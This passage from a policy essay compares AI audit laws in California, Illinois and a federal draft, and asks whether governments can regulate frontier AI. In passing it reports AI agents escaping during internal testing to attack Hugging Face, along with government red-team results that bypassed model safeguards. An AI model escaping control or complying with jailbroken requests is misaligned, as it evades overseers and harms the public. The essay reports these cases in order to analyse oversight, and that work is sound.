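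AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and it doesn't guarantee auditors access to anything. Auditors give their reports to the client, not to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor can write a favorable report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. The law does require each report to say what the auditor couldn't examine, which should make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a thorough one.

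Its companion, SB 813, became law on the same day, 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It is meant for auditors who would judge whether a system is safe, not only whether it complies with the law. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a voluntary framework under which the Government Operations Agency sets requirements for these auditors' expertise, methods and independence. When Governor Newsom signed the bill, McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But a company with weak safeguards can decline to take part, and any company that does take part will presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

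A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Its June draft would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and receive their results, and could refer cases for enforcement or revoke an auditor's licence.

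Anthropic published its own proposal for legislation the same month. It would require a developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer, though the terms the committee quotes don't forbid the developer from paying for the review. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review, including whether it agreed with the developer's risk estimate. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish what it liked, even complaints about how the developer had treated it. Anthropic also suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators, which is similar to Gujarat's central fund.

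| | Who chooses and pays | Who licenses | Who can remove the auditor | Access | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat experiment** | Researchers choose at random; central fund pays | Pollution board | Board, not the plant | Site visits and samples | Board and plant |
| **EU platform audits** | Platform | Nobody | Platform can switch | Relevant data and premises | Regulators; edited version for the public |
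| **Illinois SB 315** | Developer | Nobody | Developer can switch | Materials reasonably needed, with security limits | Developer; redacted copy for the state and public |
| **California AB 1405** | Client | State keeps a register | Client can switch; state can strike off | Not guaranteed | Client |
| **Federal draft** | Developer, from licensed firms | Federal centre | Developer can presumably switch; centre can revoke licence | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Federal centre |
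| **Anthropic's proposal** | Developer chooses; pooled funding possible | Licensing to be explored | Not specified | Unredacted risk report, best models, answers | Public |

In every AI scheme in the table, the company being audited still picks its auditor. Once California or the federal centre has a list of qualified auditors, it could change that at little cost to anyone by assigning auditors from the list and charging developers a fee to cover the work.

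### Evaluators inside the building

A yearly audit can miss a lot at a company that changes its models every few weeks. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could watch a model during training and internal testing, which is when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped. Neither company seems to have published terms yet on who will select or pay the evaluators, what they may see, who will read their findings, or whether the company can dismiss them. Because the pledges are voluntary, each company decides these terms by default.

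Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argued that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's affairs. The Gujarat results suggest that "impossible" is too strong, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks and have worried about them siding with the banks, but those examiners at least work for the government. An embedded AI evaluator who depends on the developer for both salary and building access would have neither the improved incentives nor a government employer.

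Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to give it access. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has some reason to soften its criticism, so a legal right of access would be worth more than a promise of access.

### What would an honest auditor certify?

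Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a legal limit. No law or agreed standard sets a limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be, so even a completely honest AI auditor may have little to certify. The Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises "appropriate mitigations", the auditor can confirm that the company applied some mitigations and called them appropriate. Customers who hear that the company passed an independent safety audit will probably think the auditor confirmed more than that.

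A compliance audit can still be useful. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the people named in the framework had the power to stop a release, and whether the published summary matches the internal results. These are factual questions, and a second auditor could check the answers, which outsiders have mostly had to guess until now.

An auditor can't judge the model itself without using it. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least "black-box" access, which lets it ask a system its own questions and see the answers without looking inside. This protects trade secrets, and the same test works on different models. But it can't show whether the developer followed good practice. To check that, the auditor needs access to the developer's documents and staff. The Illinois text guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't expressly mention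 the model, so a developer might argue that it only has to hand over paperwork.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test, which means lawmakers have to choose what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose a future standard allowed a model to answer at most 1% of dangerous requests, and an auditor tried 300. If the model were presumed safe, the auditor would need at least seven dangerous answers to reject that presumption at the usual 5% level. If it were presumed unsafe, the developer could show it was safe only if it gave no dangerous answers, because even one in 300 would leave too much doubt. A model that gave four would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second. The choice between them depends on how much risk the public should accept, so a more honest or skilled auditor couldn't settle it.

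Business groups cite the lack of standards to argue against the new laws. At a hearing on AB 1405, Citizen Portal reported, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and said a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". In a joint letter with technology trade groups, it described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", which is roughly fair. But the chamber also opposed SB 813 unless it was amended, arguing that the seven-member standards commission then in the bill couldn't master so many industries. It pointed instead to established standards organisations, which can draw on thousands of experts. Those organisations may well do better work, but they were late with the standards for Europe's AI Act.

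Supporters reply that standards come from doing audits. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn what a testing regime should measure was to build a prototype. The history of accounting gives this some support. American companies were already publishing audited accounts in 1938, when investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported millions of dollars of warehouse stock that didn't exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock, and the usual practice of the time didn't require them to. The next year, the profession began requiring auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts with the customers who owed them. The standard did grow out of auditing, but only after a large fraud, and an AI failure might do worse harm than losing investors money.

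Many people who comment on AI audits have a financial interest in the rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't say what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right on both points, and her example of an assessor reviewing controls it helped design is a real danger. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, as her article discloses, and would gain from rules that made accreditation matter. The chamber also has an interest, since it speaks for companies that would have to pay for audits. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but firms that already hold accreditations have a reason to prefer standards that resemble their current work. That work is often about policies and controls, and it may be a poor guide to whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

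Audits can lead to better standards only if people outside the audit firm and its client see the results. The McKesson fraud changed accounting because investigators exposed it and everybody could see which check had been missing. Illinois will publish redacted reports, and under Anthropic's proposal evaluators would publish their own. Under California's AB 1405, auditors send their reports only to the client, so registered auditors could work there for years without outsiders learning from what they find.

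## Are governments too inept to regulate AI?

No matter who audits AI companies, some public body has to read the results, decide whether a company has broken a rule, and act. Many people doubt that governments can do this. If they are right, stronger AI laws would mostly be symbolic, and it might be better to leave safety to the companies, which at least understand the technology.

People may call an agency inept because it lacks the skill or staff for a job, because it lacks the legal power to do it, or because nobody has asked it to. These problems look alike from outside, since the agency does nothing in each case, but they need different solutions. Hiring engineers won't help an agency that has no right to examine a model, and that right does little if the agency's leaders don't want to use it.

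We can sometimes tell the explanations apart by watching what happens when one thing changes. If the same staff do much better once they have a clear order and a deadline, lack of skill was not the main obstacle. If an agency has good engineers but companies turn them away, it lacks power. If it has money, power and clear orders and still fails, it is inept. Often more than one explanation applies. New York City's consumer department, for instance, said it was no expert in AI, but it also chose to wait for complaints.

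### Two rounds of orders to federal agencies

In 2019 and 2020 President Trump signed two executive orders on AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act. Together these measures required federal agencies to write plans, list their uses of AI and recruit specialists. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) broke the three texts into 45 requirements and searched in late 2022 for public evidence that agencies had carried them out.

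The researchers could confirm that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16%, and there wasn't enough evidence either way for the remaining 58%. The paper's abstract says that "fewer than 40 percent" could be verified, which is easy to misread as a failure rate above 60%. If agencies had met every requirement in the uncertain group, the success rate would have been about 84%. The true rate was probably well below that, since several of the confirmed items were more than a year late.

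Some of the missed requirements point to a lack of skill and staff. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, had not created the job category Congress had asked for to cover AI specialists. Few new specialists were joining the government anyway. In 2020, under 2% of new American PhDs in machine learning did so, compared with 60% who went into industry.

Other failures had more to do with the orders themselves. Agencies with regulatory powers were supposed to publish a plan for AI, and only five of the 41 that Lawrence and colleagues examined had done so. But the government had never published a list of which agencies had to write one. The researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for the list and got no answer. Among the five that did publish, the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human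 Services, which could draw on an AI strategy it was already working on, identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a better test of whether agencies could deliver. It contained 150 requirements by Stanford's count, many with a named official and a deadline. The White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due within 270 days on schedule, and an official told Axios (2024) that they had met the one-year deadlines too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 13 of the requirements and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that agencies had fully carried out all of them. Nine months earlier, GAO had found that two of the same offices had not fully implemented the older AI rules.

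Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that researchers could confirm only 11 of the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete. Most of the other ten had visibly started, and the researchers lacked clear evidence for only two. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71%.

Planning improved as well. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that, under a 2024 memo that accompanied the order, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) published either a plan or a statement that they didn't use AI, compared with 12% earlier. The two groups of agencies are not identical, and the later one leaves out small agencies, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

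Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) attributes federal agencies' improvement to clearer tasks, assigned responsibilities and timelines, along with pressure from Congress and the press. A drive to hire AI specialists may also have made the agencies a little more skilled, but they can't have become much more skilled in two years. Much of the earlier failure seems to have happened because nobody had given them clear instructions.

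This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agencies could regulate a frontier developer. GAO had picked requirements with clear deliverables, such as convening a council or issuing guidance, and those are the easiest to finish. The agencies' plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 14 said they were setting up safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how the safeguards would work. Nearly nine in ten of the new chief AI officers already had another main job, and 65% of agencies had not asked Congress for any money for AI. The pattern resembles the one Lauren Edelman described in employers' equal-opportunity offices. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, despite the agencies' success at carrying it out.

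### An American testing centre with $10 million

The American agency that works most closely with frontier models is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

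The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight calculates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent nearly twice the center's annual budget on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

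IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it. IFP puts the centre's funding at $15 million, which includes a temporary loan. It assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power. The $350,000 is based on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, while AI companies have paid leading researchers millions.

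The centre has nonetheless done competent work. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. That year it also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, would have let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

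The centre's lack of legal power is a clearer problem. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and the centre can't demand one or delay a release. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. That would make it harder for a future president to abolish the centre, but would not by itself give the centre power over developers.

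Skill and legal power had little to do with what happened to the centre in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that somebody had directed the centre to stop publishing its test results. The centre did stop publishing them. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

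Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry. In either case, a centre that published test results in 2025 but doesn't in 2026 still knows how to test models.

The small budget is also partly a political choice. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration has asked for less than a third of that. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the parent institute's plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, while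 cutting the institute's laboratory programmes by about 14% overall.

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the institute's roughly 3,400 staff. If a government threatens to dismiss its experts and then struggles to understand a new model, its shortage of skill is real but partly its own doing. IFP says Washington was largely unprepared when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made large-scale cyberattacks easier. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for defending power grids and other critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

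### What Britain and Europe have built

Britain set up its own institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, and ran it more like a research laboratory than a government office. The institute hired senior researchers from the AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what the companies pay.

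The institute's tests have found real weaknesses. In May 2024 it reported that all the language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get past their safeguards. By December 2025 it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but doing so was taking longer. For one kind of biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

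Companies say they made changes as a result. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that some of them led to engineering fixes or better filters. Anthropic said it restructured part of its safeguards because of one attack that the British and American testers found. These effects are stronger than those demonstrated for most of the laws and pledges that governments have tried so far. But companies have good reason to make such repairs, because they are cheap and the faults are embarrassing. There seems to be no public case of a company cancelling a release because the institute asked it to.

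*Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the UK AI Safety Institute test their models before release, although several had said at the Bletchley summit that they would. The institute couldn't require this because it has no statutory powers. Its staff were just as able that spring as a year later, when companies were giving them much more access.

By contrast, the European Union's AI Office can demand documents, examine models and impose very large fines. In 2025 it reported more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy, so only some of them supervise frontier developers. OpenAI alone employed several thousand people by then.

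| | Skill and staff | Power over developers | What its leaders want |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States: CAISSI** | About $10 million a year; able but few | None; testing is voluntary | No public test results; closer White House control |
| **United Kingdom: AI Security Institute** | About eight times as much money; senior researchers | None; testing is voluntary | Testing, research and published findings |
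| **European Union: AI Office** | Over 125 staff, shared among many tasks | Documents, access, recalls and fines | Enforcement since August 2026, so far untested |

None of the three has everything it needs, so nobody has yet seen what a well-staffed, powerful and willing AI regulator could do. That makes it equally hard to prove that governments can or can't regulate frontier AI.

### The Medicare breach

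In September 2026 the Australian government learned from OpenAI that a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been breached in June. A government that can miss an intrusion into its own health system for about three months seems unlikely to notice what is happening inside an AI company.

The breach is fair evidence of weak monitoring, but it is less clear that governments are unusually bad at monitoring. The security firm Mandiant found that 57% of the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 first heard about them from outsiders, and most of its clients are private. AI companies have been slow too, as Anthropic was with the breaches it disclosed in July.

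Protecting a government website also takes different skills from overseeing a developer, but in both cases the government depended on the company to tell it what had happened. A legal duty to report such incidents within days would have helped more than better Australian engineers if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September, but would have made no difference if OpenAI had only just found out.

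### Two things governments did well

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020. The first vaccine received emergency authorisation less than seven months later, on 11 December, whereas new vaccines had usually taken years. The programme's budget grew to roughly $18 billion. The government could give its suppliers priority for scarce materials, and federal law shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits. The government also removed much of the commercial risk by agreeing to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, and by paying other companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished.

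Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine, and the underlying research was decades old. Distribution also went badly at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December but reached about three million. The programme is also an awkward precedent for regulation, because the government was paying companies to do something they already wanted to do, whereas an AI regulator will often ask a company to delay a product.

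Commercial aviation is a closer comparison. In 1968–77, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. By 2018–22, it was one for every 13.7 million, a nearly 40-fold improvement, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. Better engines and navigation account for some of this, but regulators decided which aircraft could fly and who could fly them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground an aircraft model overnight, spends roughly $1.7 billion a year on its safety office, about 170 times CAISSI's budget.

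Aviation regulators needed information as much as power. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes what it finds. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The FAA generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Airlines had strong reasons to cooperate, since a crash kills their own crew and frightens away customers.

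Even this system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who knew the aircraft better than FAA inspectors did. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's engineers to make up for its lack of expertise would run the same risk. But the failure came from handing the work to the company, so it hardly supports self-regulation.

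### How we count failures

Anyone can find examples that make governments look useless or wonderful. Medicare is in the news because something went wrong, and Warp Speed is famous because it went right. But failures generally get more attention. If an agency botches 50 of its 1,000 tasks, and reporters cover 60% of the failures and 1% of the successes, readers will see about 30 stories of failure and nine or ten of success. About three-quarters of the stories will be about failure, though the agency succeeds 95% of the time.

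For that reason, the study by Lawrence and colleagues is stronger evidence than any number of anecdotes. They checked every requirement in the three texts, whether or not anyone had complained about it. GAO's perfect score is weaker evidence because GAO chose which 13 requirements to check. A similarly complete list of regulators' dealings with companies, including inspections that found nothing wrong, would help.

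A clumsy regulator could still be better than none, depending on how companies behave when nobody can overrule them. AI companies know more about their models than any government does, but they have more to lose by acting on what they know. Suppose a company's testers find 80% of the dangerous faults in its models, but the company fixes only 30% of those because fixing the rest would delay a release. It then removes 24% of all the dangerous faults. A regulator that finds only 30% of the faults, but can order the company to fix every one it finds, would remove 30%. If the company fixed half of what it found, it would remove 40%, and the regulator would be the worse choice. The case for leaving safety to the companies therefore depends on how often they act against their own commercial interest, which nobody has measured well.

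The available evidence doesn't favour the companies much. They scored an average of 53% on their 2023 promises to the White House, while Stanford could confirm that federal agencies had completed 71% of their 180-day tasks. The two figures measure different things, so they can only be compared loosely, but they don't suggest that companies are more reliable. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had technical expertise, yet they did no better than non-members at cutting pollution.

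Most proposals have the company do the testing and the government check it, which requires much less government expertise than if the government did everything itself. American car-safety regulators, for example, run crash tests but don't design cars.

### Is the law too slow?

Another argument is that legislation can't keep up with AI, however able the officials who write it. *Law Proofing the Future*, an article by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, makes an unusually full case for this view. He thinks societies respond to each new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, first with wonder, then with fear, then with rules.

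He argues that those rules tend to be bad because lawmakers have to guess where the technology is going. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. The procedures for amending a rule are so burdensome that agencies avoid them, so the rule stays the same while the technology changes. Small companies often can't cope with this, though large ones can. When Mississippi required social media services to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

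Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and negligence. As he puts it, "Fraud is still fraud." The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv over its weapons scanners is good evidence for this part of his argument, because it rested on a statute from 1914.

But general law of this kind mostly works after somebody has been hurt. The victim has to know who caused the harm, prove it, and find a defendant who can pay. A job applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that they had grounds to sue, and no AI company could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. Courts are also slow, and judges have no laboratory to test a model. If a lack of expertise disqualifies agencies, it should worry us about courts too.

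Whether regulation keeps up with technology also depends on how legislators write the law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" rather than listing dangerous machines, so it also covers warehouse robots that nobody had imagined then. Deaths at work fell from 651 in 1974 to 124 in 2024–25. The decline of mining and heavy industry explains a good deal of that fall, but the act clearly hasn't become obsolete.

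The other way to keep a law current is to keep its principles fixed and let the technical details change. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) looks for this approach in eight European digital laws, including the AI Act, using 14 criteria. Most of the laws require officials to collect data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a review optional. Under all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, won't have its first review until 2030.

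He would keep rights and liability in the main statute, move thresholds and test methods into rules that officials can amend quickly, and let national authorities or technical bodies trigger a review when agreed conditions are met. The AI Act already works this way for its computing threshold, which the Commission can change without a new act, while California's legislature has to vote on any change to its own. But officials who can tighten a rule in a month can loosen it just as quickly, with few people watching. Europe's delayed high-risk rules also show that moving the details out of the statute doesn't help if the people writing them are late.

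General duties have a similar difficulty. Companies complained, with some justification, that Colorado's "reasonable care" standard was too vague about what they had to do. Someone has to decide what is reasonable for a particular model at a particular time, so an adaptable law needs a more capable agency than a rigid one does. Britain's 1974 act came with a new inspectorate, whose officers can enter a workplace without an appointment and immediately stop a dangerous machine. A general duty of care for AI would stay up to date, but it would change very little if it were enforced by 28 people who had to ask permission to see the model.
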